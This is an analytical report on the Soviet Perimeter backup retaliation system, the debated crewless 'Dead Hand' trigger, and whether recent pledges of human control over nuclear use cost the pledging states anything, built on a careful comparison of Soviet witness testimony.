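# The Soviet Perimeter system and the cost of promising human control over nuclear weapons

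## What is automatic retaliation, and when is a promise costless?

Automatic retaliation means answering a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons without any human deciding to do so after the attack. A system that does this is called a dead hand. The closest known example is Perimeter, a Soviet and now Russian backup system for ordering retaliation when the normal command links no longer work. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still take the last step. Newspapers and some scholars call Perimeter "Dead Hand", which obscures the officers' role. Since 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have made public, nonbinding pledges that humans will control decisions on nuclear use. It is an open question whether the pledges required the four governments to give up anything they had built, planned or wanted.

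Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to strike back. For the threat to work, enough weapons must survive a surprise attack, and so must nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders decide on nuclear use and order it. Brookings' *Strategic Command and Control*, a Cold War study of the American system, criticizes US leaders and analysts for spending twenty-five years improving and protecting weapons while neglecting the vulnerable network that would have to direct them. An enemy could exploit that weakness with a decapitating strike, which aims to kill the leaders or cut the links they need to order retaliation.

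Guarding against such a strike is difficult because nuclear weapons must meet two conflicting demands. They must always fire when the rightful authority orders it, and never otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of launch procedures in nine nuclear-armed states, call this the "always/never" dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. They also distinguish the legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry one out. In the United States, only the president has the authority, while crews far down the chain of command have the ability. A decapitating strike could therefore leave crews with working missiles but nobody with the right to order them to fire.

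### Four remedies for a decapitating strike

One remedy is launch on warning, in which a state fires after its sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands, while its leaders are still alive to give the order. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified American records, dates a rudimentary capability to the early 1960s, when new radars were expected to give about fifteen minutes' notice of incoming missiles. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, confer with the president and send the order. Analysts on the National Security Council staff had been less sure. They thought it essential not to fire missiles on a false warning, since missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled.

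The North American air defence command received a false warning on 9 November 1979. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at fifty-fifty and reported a malfunction, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green recount in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, raised another objection to launch on warning in 1979, which was that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. His superiors kept the option anyway. Launch on warning leaves the decision with a person but allows only a few minutes to make it.

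A government can instead pre-delegate, authorizing subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various forms. If leaders don't delegate authority, officers may make their own arrangements. In June 1950 Curtis LeMay, who commanded the US strategic bombers, secretly agreed with the general in charge of the bombs that LeMay's command would take them over if a nuclear attack cut it off from the president. The danger is that more people can start a nuclear war, and one of them may be mistaken or disloyal. But a person still decides whether to retaliate, after the attack and with at least some idea of what has happened.

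The slowest remedy, and usually the most expensive, is to make sure that forces and command posts survive. McNamara preferred it. According to a witness, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Missile submarines serve the same end, and a Carnegie Endowment (2019) essay rates them the most survivable part of the American force. The essay proposes "decide under attack", which would let the president order a later response instead of having to fire at once or lose the chance. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, went further in *Loose cannons* (2020). He wanted to drop launch on warning altogether and build a command system robust enough to make retaliation possible after an attack. Soviet planners also saw an advantage in riding out an attack, because it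 gave leaders time to choose a reply. The weakness of this approach is that the defender has to predict correctly what will survive.

A dead hand can retaliate even if no one with the authority to order a launch survives. The leaders choose in advance, and sensors and software trigger the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz describe automated nuclear use as a computer system that, once activated, could launch without further human intervention. They note that people would still have to design and activate the system, and might be able to override it. Killing the leadership no longer prevents retaliation, and nobody gets to look at the evidence and conclude that it is wrong.

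In practice, automatic systems and pre-delegation are easy to confuse. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?*, a May 2026 press report that draws on South Korean intelligence, says North Korea's revised rules require a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system. It also quotes Andrei Lankov, a Korea specialist, on the motive. He thinks American and Israeli decapitation attacks on Iran's leadership had terrified Pyongyang. But the quoted rule doesn't describe a machine. Officers with standing instructions could carry it out, which would be pre-delegation. The report is also inconsistent about whether the text is a law or a constitution. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, interprets the constitutional revision as writing command-and-control procedures into the supreme law. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*,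 reported in November, when the document appeared online, that it strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces. These sources don't establish that North Korea has a dead hand.

### Three acts, and where the human stands

Retaliation involves three acts: detecting an attack, deciding to retaliate, and transmitting and carrying out the order. Much of the confusion comes from treating them as one. The official American list of command functions, which the Washington think tank CSIS reproduces, has five entries, and all but advance planning fit this division. Warning and attack assessment belong to detection, "decisionmaking conferencing" to the decision, and the reception of orders and the direction of forces to transmission.

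Machines took over much of the work of detecting attacks and transmitting launch orders decades ago. Early-warning systems process radar and satellite data before any officer sees an alert. Since 1968 the United States has had an automated network for sending launch messages. Horowitz and colleagues explain that a person had to start it, but it could then deliver the message even if the command centres were destroyed. Both superpowers also built command rockets, missiles that carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch orders in flight. Some of this automation has caused no controversy, but people disagree about letting a machine decide whether to launch.

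Launch on warning depends on radars and satellites that detect missiles still in flight. Other sensors detect nuclear explosions, as the American Bomb Alarm System did around 1960. A dead hand could wait for explosions, which would avoid the kind of false alarm that Petrov faced. It would still have to treat silence on the communication links as a sign that the leaders were dead, and a broken link can produce the same silence.

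Engineers use the metaphor of a loop to describe the human role in such acts. A human is in the loop when the action cannot happen unless a person takes a positive step. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. The crew of an American missile silo is in the loop in the plain sense, because the missile cannot launch without the crew's action. A human on the loop supervises a machine that goes ahead unless someone stops it. Horowitz and colleagues reconstruct one stage of Perimeter this way. If the system was active and its sensors had registered a nuclear explosion, launch authority passed to the bunker crew after a delay of between fifteen minutes and an hour, unless the General Staff ordered a halt.

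When humans are out of the loop, the machine acts without human involvement. In one limited nuclear example, Russian missiles that no longer have American targets in peacetime would reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically if launched without a flight plan. A dead hand would automate the decision to launch as well. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), an engineering paper, suggests that leaving the human out may be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible. The paper is about aircraft and spacecraft, but a decapitating strike would also make such communication impossible, which is why the idea still attracts nuclear planners.

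The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe single acts better than whole systems. On the account above, Perimeter had the General Staff on the loop at one stage and a crew in the loop at the next. A government could therefore truthfully say that a human is in the loop even if nearly everything else in the system is automated. Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee judgement. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq made the final decision to fire, and they shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted the automated radar.

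### When a promise costs nothing

A pledge is costless if the state would have done the same thing without it. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is therefore costless if the state's leaders would have kept humans in control anyway. Otherwise, the cost is whatever the leaders valued in the policy they gave up.

States with secure nuclear forces may give up little by promising human control. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government confident of its ability to strike back gains little from risky automation, while one that fears losing its forces or its command system has more reason to accept the risk. But governments also fund systems they do not need, so these incentives may not predict what they build.

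Nobody can observe the policy that a government would have followed without its promise. This report therefore judges the cost of a promise by what the government owned, paid for and considered, and sorts that cost into four grades.

The clearest cost a promise can carry is the loss of a deployed system, because crews train on it and war plans depend on it. Launch on warning has been hard to give up. George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, a close variant. Neither changed the posture. An American promise to abandon launch on warning would have had a cost in the strictest sense, but a promise of human control doesn't require abandoning it, because the president still decides whether to launch.

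Next, a state may give up a funded plan, which is a capability it has decided to acquire but does not yet have. The evidence for such a plan is a budget line, a contract or a programme office, not speeches or articles by enthusiasts.

The third grade is a design that officials studied and rejected. A promise never to build it often gives up nothing, but officials sometimes reverse a rejection. In August 1962 McNamara turned down Air Force plans to deploy MIDAS, an early satellite system for spotting missile launches, because he thought it cost too much and duplicated other sensors. Senior officials later changed their minds, and by the early 1970s the United States had warning satellites in orbit. Had McNamara promised in 1962 never to build such satellites, the promise would have seemed to give up nothing, but within ten years it would have ruled out a system that officials wanted.

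The last category is a future option, which the state has not built, funded or seriously studied but might one day want. Its value is the hardest to estimate. An option can be valuable even if nobody ever uses it, because it keeps an adversary uncertain. Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear planning stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but also that Soviet planners must remain uncertain about how it would respond. A government that credibly rules out an option loses that uncertainty, though it is less clear how much a nonbinding statement rules out.

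Secrecy makes all of these judgements less certain. Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented, as the National Security Archive points out, and the date at which American planners believed they could launch on warning remains classified. The lack of any record of a funded plan or a rejected design is therefore only weak evidence that no such plan or design existed.

Russia, which built the nearest thing to a dead hand, took no part in the joint promises of human control that the United States, Britain and France made in a 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Both texts came from small groups to which Russia did not belong, so its absence alone is weak evidence that it had something to lose by promising. In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Russia said it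 ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, according to an unofficial translation that the Arms Control Association cites. If a crew really does take Perimeter's last step, Russia may have been able to make that statement without changing anything.

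## How did Perimeter work?

Perimeter combined sensors, a bunker crew and a set of command rockets into a backup way to send the launch order. In most accounts, the leaders switch the system on in a crisis, the crew fires the rockets, and machines carry out every other step.

### Why the Soviet Union had so little time

The Soviet Union could expect less warning of an attack than the United States, mostly because of geography. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) compares the warning available to each country. American submarines can fire from waters close to Russia, and their missiles then arrive in about fifteen minutes or less. Russian submarines do not patrol close to the American coast, so their missiles take about twenty-five minutes. American radars also detect incoming missiles early in their flight, while Russian radars stand much closer to the targets and detect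 them later.

Commanders usually want confirmation from both satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radars, which track the missile afterwards, before they believe an alarm. In most of Podvig's scenarios, the United States has that confirmation 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia may detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and may not have confirmation until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. Its satellites cannot detect missiles fired from the Pacific. These figures describe the Russian network of the mid-2000s, which had decayed since the Soviet collapse, but the distances were the same in the 1980s.

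Podvig infers that in peacetime Soviet commanders could not count on early warning to let them launch their missiles in time. They seem to have assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, when they would have time to disperse submarines and mobile launchers and move the leaders to protected command centres. Perimeter depended on the same assumption, since someone had to switch it on before an attack.

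New American weapons made the problem worse. Before Trident, American submarine missiles were accurate enough to hit cities but not silos or command posts. In late 1983, the United States also began to station the Pershing II ballistic missile in West Germany. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, told American interviewers that its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because it could not reach most Soviet missiles. His interview is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of testimony made for the Pentagon. Kataev's department considered the early 1980s a pre-war period and kept someone on duty through the night. But work on Perimeter had begun in 1974, before either weapon entered service, so neither can have been the original reason for it.

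### The ordinary launch order

Perimeter was a backup for a fast command system. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general formerly responsible for control systems in the Strategic Rocket Forces, gave the timings in the same collection. Satellites could detect a missile attack at launch, about 30 minutes before impact. Soviet commanders didn't consider the attack confirmed until radar showed where the missiles were heading, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order from Moscow then took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country.

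Korobushin thought this left enough time even if the leaders needed more than ten minutes to decide. But if they took exactly ten minutes, and the missiles needed the 60 seconds of preparation he mentions, the first Soviet missile would leave its silo only about three minutes before the first warhead launched from the United States arrived. If a submarine fired at Moscow and the sensors agreed only ten minutes before impact, as in Podvig's worst case, leaders who deliberated for ten minutes would be dead before they had finished. The 13-second figure comes from notes of a one-hour conversation in December 1992, so it may not be exact.

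*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on Russian nuclear weapons, describes what happens after a warning of attack. The warning goes to the central command posts, where duty officers judge whether it is credible. In a surprise attack, the warning also activates Kazbek, a communications network with terminals for the supreme commander, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The supreme commander can then issue a preliminary command, which connects the links of the command system so that a launch order can pass through them, but does not launch any weapons. If he decides to strike, the General Staff sends the launch order with the codes that release the weapons.

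The chapter also describes how a retaliatory strike could go ahead without the supreme commander. The equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with him, and sensors must have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. He must also have authorised this kind of strike in advance, probably at the same time as the preliminary command. If all three conditions are met, the central command centre or a reserve one can launch with its own codes. This is pre-delegation, with two technical checks to stop subordinates from using the authority too soon.

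In the chapter, "Perimeter" refers only to the command rockets and the post that controls them, which are one of the channels that could carry such an order. Journalists have generally used the name for the whole chain, including the sensors and the bunker. This difference explains some of the disagreement about whether Perimeter was automatic, because the rockets could be a highly automated radio link while people still decided whether to use it.

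### From the switch to the silos

The best-known account of the whole chain comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who helped develop the system. The journalist Nicholas Thompson spoke with him at length, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, and published the account in *Wired* in 2009. Thompson also described the steps in a radio interview with Raz (2009). David Hoffman, another American journalist, gave a similar description. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) had already pieced together how the system worked from interviews with Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had confirmed key details.

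These sources are less independent than they look. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says in its notes that there is almost no information about Russian command and control, and it lists Blair and Yarynich among the few works the chapter's description is based on. Where the chapter, Blair and Thompson agree, they may partly be repeating the same few people.

A person starts the sequence, but accounts differ on who. Thompson says someone in the defence ministry turns the system on, while Hoffman says the Soviet leader does. Blair says the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district, which in a real crisis would probably be a bunker about 40 miles south of the capital. All three could be describing the same act if the leader makes the decision and the General Staff transmits it. Blair adds that the message contains part of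 the codes that unlock the missiles. The General Staff normally holds these codes so that nobody lower down can launch without authority. Until the message arrives, the bunker crew cannot order a launch.

Once on, the system watches for nuclear explosions. Korobushin lists sensors for light, radioactivity and overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast. Yarynich's list, as Thompson reports it, includes seismic, radiation and pressure sensors. An earthquake shakes the ground without producing a flash or radioactivity, so a system that required several signals at once would be harder to set off by accident. The number and location of the sensors are unclear. Blair places the explosions near the station, whereas the chapter refers to the whole national territory.

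If the sensors registered an attack, the equipment automatically tested its links to the General Staff. Several accounts describe this step, but the waiting period is less certain. According to Yarynich, if the links still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that officials were alive to give the order themselves. If the links were dead, launch authority moved to the bunker immediately. In the account by Horowitz and colleagues, the delay came before the transfer of authority, and the General Staff could call a halt. The 15-minute and one-hour figures seem to come from Yarynich alone. His version explains these figures better, because a General Staff that could still order a halt would not need a backup.

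The transfer gives the decision to people far below the usual level. Thompson speaks of "some junior official in a bunker". Hoffman describes three duty officers in a deep underground bunker shaped like a globe, who would have to decide whether to launch the rockets. The other accounts do not repeat the bunker's shape or the number of officers. Blair also describes a small team in the bunker, but says it carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else is totally automated. Both versions keep humans in the loop, but officers who have to make a decision are a stronger safeguard than officers who work through a checklist. Korobushin went further and said that nobody needed to push a button, which other Soviet witnesses dispute.

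When the crew acts, the bunker sends a complete launch order through a buried low-frequency antenna to the command rockets, which Blair says could be as far as 600 miles away. The rockets record the order and launch themselves. Korobushin says their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the minimum he gives for ordinary missile silos. The original model of the rocket climbed to about 4,000 kilometres and came down 4,500 kilometres away, according to missilery.info, a Russian reference site that draws on the histories of the firms involved. Korobushin is therefore wrong, at least about that model, when he says the rockets went into orbit. From 4,000 kilometres up, a transmitter has a direct line to points on the ground nearly 6,000 kilometres away, so one rocket could broadcast to most of the country. The chapter says the broadcast lasts between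 20 and 50 minutes, and Blair gives a flight time of 30.

In the last step, the nuclear missiles launch, and the sources agree that machines can bypass the local crews. A missile in a silo receives the order and the codes from the rocket and can fire without its regiment's duty officers. Blair says the same of truck-mounted missiles, but the chapter makes the claim only for silos. Blair's wider claim needs more support than he gives it, because a mobile launcher needs a crew at least to drive it to a firing position. Submarines and bombers can probably also receive the signal, directly or through relay stations, but a bomber's crew would still have to fly the mission.

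A Soviet exercise on 13 November 1984 used nearly the whole chain. According to Blair, the General Staff sent its activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of a field of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan, and one of them launched toward a target area in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual. The exercise is good evidence that a rocket in flight could launch a missile from its silo. It is much weaker evidence about the bunker, because an exercise can't show what the crew would do if the explosions were real.

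### A real strike and a false alarm

Suppose that during a crisis American submarines fire at Moscow and missiles leave silos in the United States at the same moment. About five minutes later, Soviet satellites and radars both indicate an attack. The Soviet leader has ten minutes before the first warheads arrive. He is not certain the attack is real, so he switches Perimeter on and holds back the launch order. At minute 15 the warheads destroy Moscow. The sensors register the explosions, and the communication link to the General Staff fails. If Yarynich's account is right, the bunker crew then has the authority to launch.

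The second wave, the missiles from the United States, takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so it has not yet reached the Soviet silos. The crew has perhaps a quarter of an hour to fire the command rockets and launch the silo missiles before it lands. With the delay that Horowitz and colleagues describe, that time would pass before the crew received any authority, and only missiles that survived the second wave could be launched. The Soviet Union could still retaliate, because the command rockets transmit for at least 20 minutes and it had built its silos to withstand nearby explosions, but the strike would be smaller.

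In this example, Perimeter works only if the leader has switched it on. If an attack came without a prior crisis and killed him and the General Staff before they acted, the bunker crew would have neither the authority nor the full codes. Perimeter would then be useless against the kind of strike it was supposed to answer. Soviet planners may have accepted this gap because they considered a surprise attack in peacetime very unlikely.

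If a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 reached a leader who had Perimeter, he could switch the system on instead of launching at once. After half an hour, no missiles would have landed and the sensors would have recorded no explosions, so launch authority would not pass to the bunker.

In a worse version, something makes the sensors falsely register a nuclear explosion. The equipment then tests the links and detects that the General Staff is still connected. The timer runs, no further signs of attack arrive, and the system shuts down after an hour at most. The crew would receive launch authority by mistake only if the sensors and the links failed together. That is unlikely if the failures have separate causes, but a nuclear accident near a command post could produce a real explosion and cut the lines at the same time. The system would correctly detect both, and only the officers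 in the bunker could work out that there was no attack.

### From Signal to service

Perimeter grew out of earlier attempts to speed up the delivery of orders. In 1967 the Soviet Union began work on Signal, a system that reportedly let headquarters send missile units any of about 30 ready-made commands. Signal still needed working communication lines, and by the early 1970s the military feared that an enemy could jam them. Missilery.info gives this fear as the reason for building a rocket to carry the order, and does not mention the possibility that Soviet leaders might be dead. A government decree of 30 August 1974 gave the job to Yuzhnoye, a missile design bureau in Ukraine.

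The designers finished a draft in December 1975. They took an existing missile, which NATO called the SS-17, and replaced its warheads with a radio transmitter and a compressed-gas system that kept the transmitter pointing the right way in flight. The first test launch took place on 26 December 1979 with a dummy transmitter. The programme had set aside ten rockets for testing, but the commission in charge was satisfied after seven launches, of which six succeeded and one partly succeeded. Korobushin headed that commission, so he knew the rockets well, whether or not his claim about the button is true.

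During the tests, a command rocket in flight sent orders that launched three types of nuclear-capable missile. Engineers had first fitted these missiles with extra antennas and receivers, and later made the same changes to all the launchers and command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Before the tests ended, the government asked that the command rockets also be able to send orders to submarines and bombers.

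Sources disagree about when Perimeter entered service. Some accounts give 1983, Raz writes that the Soviet Union built it in 1984, and missilery.info dates the start of combat duty to January 1985. The January 1985 date is the most convincing because it is specific and falls two months after the exercise Blair describes. The earlier dates may refer to the rockets, which had passed their flight tests by March 1982 and could perhaps have served in an emergency before the rest of the system was ready. However, missilery.info also dates the end of testing to 1986, without explaining the discrepancy. Testing may have continued after the system went on duty, perhaps for the links to submarines and bombers.

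Blair identifies the command rocket in the November 1984 exercise as an SS-20, a mobile missile, but the rocket that went on duty the following January was a converted SS-17. Either he was mistaken about the type or the Soviet Union was already testing a successor. The second explanation is plausible, because by 1993 he described command rockets both in SS-17 silos and on mobile launchers. The original rockets came off duty in June 1995 under the START I arms treaty, and newer systems with the same purpose replaced them.

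The accounts give a decree number, a list of manufacturers and a first flight date for the rockets. They have no comparable details for the sensors and the bunker, where they rely on the memories of a few officers and officials. Several of these witnesses mention the sensors, so it is fairly certain that they existed. The bunker probably had a crew, but the witnesses disagree about what the crew had to do before the rockets could fly.

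## Did the Soviet Union plan a system with no human in it?

Soviet engineers very probably designed a trigger that would have fired Perimeter's command rockets without a crew. The evidence for this design is also the best evidence that any state has planned the kind of system that a human-control pledge forbids. Most of it comes from the Pentagon study by John Hines, a former US Army signal officer, and his colleagues. Hines interviewed Soviet generals, engineers and officials for the study as the Cold War ended. Four of them discussed a system called the "Dead Hand". They agreed that the idea had existed but disagreed about whether anyone had built it.

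### Four witnesses

On 10 December 1992, Hines interviewed Korobushin, a retired colonel-general and former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Hines asked about Presidential Directive 59, an American strategy document that, according to published accounts, suggested attacking the Soviet leadership and its command system early in a war. Korobushin said the directive would have been futile. He said "right now we have a system in place" that would automatically launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone, and he called it the Dead Hand. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was not on and was "to be activated only during a crisis".

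If Korobushin's description was accurate, the Soviet Union had a dead hand, though it kept the system switched off. The crisis switch does not put a human in the loop, because nobody decides anything after the attack.

Four days later Hines raised the subject with Andrian Danilevich, a colonel-general who had served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and had advised its chiefs on doctrine and strategy from 1984. According to the record that Hines and colleagues made from a tape, Danilevich gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. He first said that once seismic activity showed a massive hit, a missile went up and signalled the automatic use of the remaining weapons, which sounds like Korobushin's system. Hines pointed out that in the American version someone had to push a button to launch the rocket. "Yes, that's right," Danilevich replied, without making clear whether he meant the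 American rockets, the Soviet ones or both.

Hines then asked about automatic systems that would guarantee retaliation after the leaders had died. Danilevich said that both countries had had such ideas, but that this was "a dangerous business because automation is automation". Such a system could start a nuclear war by accident. "So this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice," he said.

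Hines suggested that an on/off switch might help. Danilevich answered that the approach was now different, with a reserve of mobile and submarine missiles that an enemy could hardly destroy and several command centres that could each send the launch order. He said a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. His list of ways to send the order ended with "the system of automatic missiles", so he evidently believed that the command rockets existed.

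The most detailed account came from Viktor Surikov, who was deputy director of a central missile research institute from 1976 to 1992. He told Hines on 11 September 1993 that he and his staff had designed the system, with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. According to the notes that Hines and colleagues published, he presented the design to Mozzhorin, his institute's director, and to Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry. Both approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

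In the same interview, Surikov said that the truly knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles, launch systems and communications could survive an American attack and respond effectively, if at all. An engineer who thought so had good reason to want a machine that would respond to the first explosions at once. Danilevich had much less reason to want one, because he expected enough weapons to survive and several command centres to be able to use them.

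The fourth witness was Kataev, the Central Committee official, who also advised Mikhail Gorbachev, according to the catalogue of the Hoover Institution's *Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), a blog post that summarises his interview, describes two triggers for the command rockets and presents both as real. The central command can fire the rockets by hand when it has detected an attack and has no time for the normal launch procedure. Alternatively, the leaders can lift a block on firing, after which sensors launch the rockets if they register a flash, a seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density. Kataev's version would therefore include both a human-operated system and a dead hand, sharing the same rockets.

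### Who was in a position to know

Burr and Savranskaya (2009) introduced the National Security Archive's publication of the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. They write that several interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed, for use only in crises. They cite the same four men, but two of them said the opposite. The other two, Korobushin and Kataev, were not independent witnesses, because Hines interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office and Kataev took part. Hines and colleagues explain that they tried to question people alone, so that interviewees would not influence each other's answers, but sometimes could not.

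The records also differ in quality. Hines and colleagues rank transcripts of tapes first, records based on notes second and summaries from memory last. Only Danilevich's testimony on the Dead Hand comes from a tape, and one phrase in it is unclear. The transcriber guessed that he said the idea was "not being realized". In his next sentence, which doesn't depend on that guess, Danilevich said the idea was rejected and not developed.

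Korobushin's interview survives as an English summary of notes from a conversation in Russian. Within a few lines, the summary shifts from saying that a system is in place "right now" to saying that it "would have been triggered" by its sensors. Korobushin or the note-taker may have confused an existing system with a planned one. Korobushin also got some facts wrong. He said that in 1977 the Soviet Union developed a system for ordering missile launches, but the command rocket first flew in December 1979.

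The interviews took place after the Soviet collapse, when the witnesses had reasons to tell the story in different ways. Korobushin was explaining to an American why an attack on the Soviet leadership could not have succeeded. Danilevich, who had spent 26 years on the General Staff, was portraying it as careful. Surikov's testimony is the hardest to explain as boasting, because a man who wanted credit for inventing the Dead Hand would probably not add that the military had turned it down. He may have wanted to blame Korobushin for the rejection, but that would still mean the military had rejected the system.

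The witnesses also contradicted each other on other subjects. Korobushin said that the Soviet military had never considered limited nuclear strikes, even in theory. Danilevich said the General Staff had designed several options for them, including one that aimed six missiles at Europe and two at the United States. He explained the disagreement by saying that the General Staff did not normally involve the Rocket Forces in such planning, and certainly not the research institutes. If secrecy divided people in this way, each of the four may have told the truth about the part of the system he knew. Danilevich advised Akhromeyev and would have been well placed to hear of a decision by him. But Korobushin had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems and should have known what equipment they had.

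Akhromeyev died in 1991, before Korobushin described the Dead Hand, so nobody could then ask him about it. Hines had met him twice before he died. *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, another version of the interview record, from OSD Net Assessment, reports that Akhromeyev said in February 1991 that the General Staff had worked from the early 1970s to 1986 or 1987 to ensure absolute control over nuclear weapons. He gestured as if holding a horse's reins as he said it. He was talking about unauthorised use, not automatic retaliation, but a man with this priority could easily have rejected a trigger that no human controlled.

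Hines also interviewed Mozzhorin, who could have confirmed that he had approved the design, but Burr and Savranskaya cite no passage from him on the subject. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), doesn't provide a separate check because it also relies on interviews with former Soviet officials.

### Korobushin's two roles

The sharpest conflict concerns Korobushin. He told Hines that the Dead Hand was in place, but nine months later Surikov said Korobushin had persuaded Akhromeyev to reject it. Other evidence suggests that Akhromeyev listened to him. When Hines asked Akhromeyev in March 1990 which officers could explain the analysis behind Soviet strategic decisions, Akhromeyev recommended Korobushin. But Korobushin also described losing two arguments with Akhromeyev, one about exercises with limited strikes and the other about withdrawing troops from East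 Germany.

The two men may have been talking about different things. Korobushin had headed the commission that tested the command rockets, so the system he called "in place" may have been Perimeter itself. Surikov was describing a new trigger for those rockets. Korobushin could have advised against the new trigger because he thought the existing system was good enough, and still have boasted to an American about what that system could do.

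It does not fully explain his remark that nobody needed to push a button. He said this after describing how the rockets would send launch codes to the other missiles, so he may have meant only the crews at the silos, whom the signal could bypass. But he had also said that the sensors would cause the rockets to launch. Either he left out the bunker crew, perhaps because he considered their work a formality, or he believed that the rockets could launch without them.

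The date of the decision would help to show what Akhromeyev rejected. Surikov did not give one, but Hines inferred that it was after 6 September 1984, when Akhromeyev became Chief of the General Staff. Akhromeyev may have made the decision earlier, since he had been first deputy chief since 1979 and, according to OSD Net Assessment, head of the staff's main operations directorate before that. If Hines was right, the decision came only a few months before Perimeter went on duty in January 1985, or later, and Surikov's trigger would have been an addition to a finished or nearly finished system. If the decision came earlier, Akhromeyev may have been choosing between a bunker crew and no crew at all.

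Surikov did not say why Akhromeyev rejected the design. Danilevich's reason, the danger of accidental war, is plausible, but he did not mention Surikov's proposal or any particular meeting. He may have been describing the same decision or a common attitude on the General Staff.

It is also unclear whether a rejection by the General Staff would have ended the matter. Burr and Savranskaya report that the study concluded that the arms industry often prevailed over the military and even built weapons the armed services did not want. If so, Baklanov's approval would have mattered a good deal. Danilevich disagreed, saying that the General Staff had the decisive voice on military technology. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded by its claims about the industrialists either. There is no testimony that anyone revived Surikov's trigger after Akhromeyev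 turned it down.

### One name for two designs

Some of the disagreement comes from the name "Dead Hand". Korobushin introduced the term, but Hines used it in his questions to Danilevich and Surikov, who each had to work out what Hines meant by it. Surikov took it to mean his sensor trigger. Danilevich first talked about command rockets, remarked that the Soviet side had called its system "something different", and only later discussed fully automatic retaliation. His two answers are consistent if the first was about Perimeter and the second about a crewless version of it.

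The later habit of calling Perimeter "Dead Hand" adds to the confusion. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's comment on Thompson's *Wired* article, uses both names. A reader who goes from it to Surikov's interview could conclude that nobody built Perimeter, and one who starts with Surikov's design could conclude that Perimeter had no crew. Both conclusions conflict with the better evidence about the rockets and the bunker.

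Blair's description of the system also changed. His 1993 *New York Times* article was about a doomsday system, which he later called semi-automatic. The emphasis changed more than the facts, because the 1993 article already described the crew. The later term is more accurate, since "doomsday machine" suggests something that works without people. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system, dropped it, and chose one that kept duty officers in the bunker. His account agrees with Surikov's on the main point, that the Soviet Union had a crewless design but did not adopt it.

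### Rockets without the automatic trigger

The simplest reading is that the Soviet Union deployed the command rockets but not the crewless trigger. Surikov said almost exactly that about the trigger, and the history of the rockets is well documented. Danilevich's testimony also fits if the seismic signal in his first answer allowed the crew to act rather than launching the rocket by itself. Yarynich described the sensors that way.

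Kataev's testimony fits less well, but his position may explain why. He worked on the Central Committee's side of the defence industry, where Baklanov had approved the trigger. He could have known the approved design in detail without knowing that the military had refused it. This is a guess that his papers, which fill twenty boxes at the Hoover Institution, might confirm or refute.

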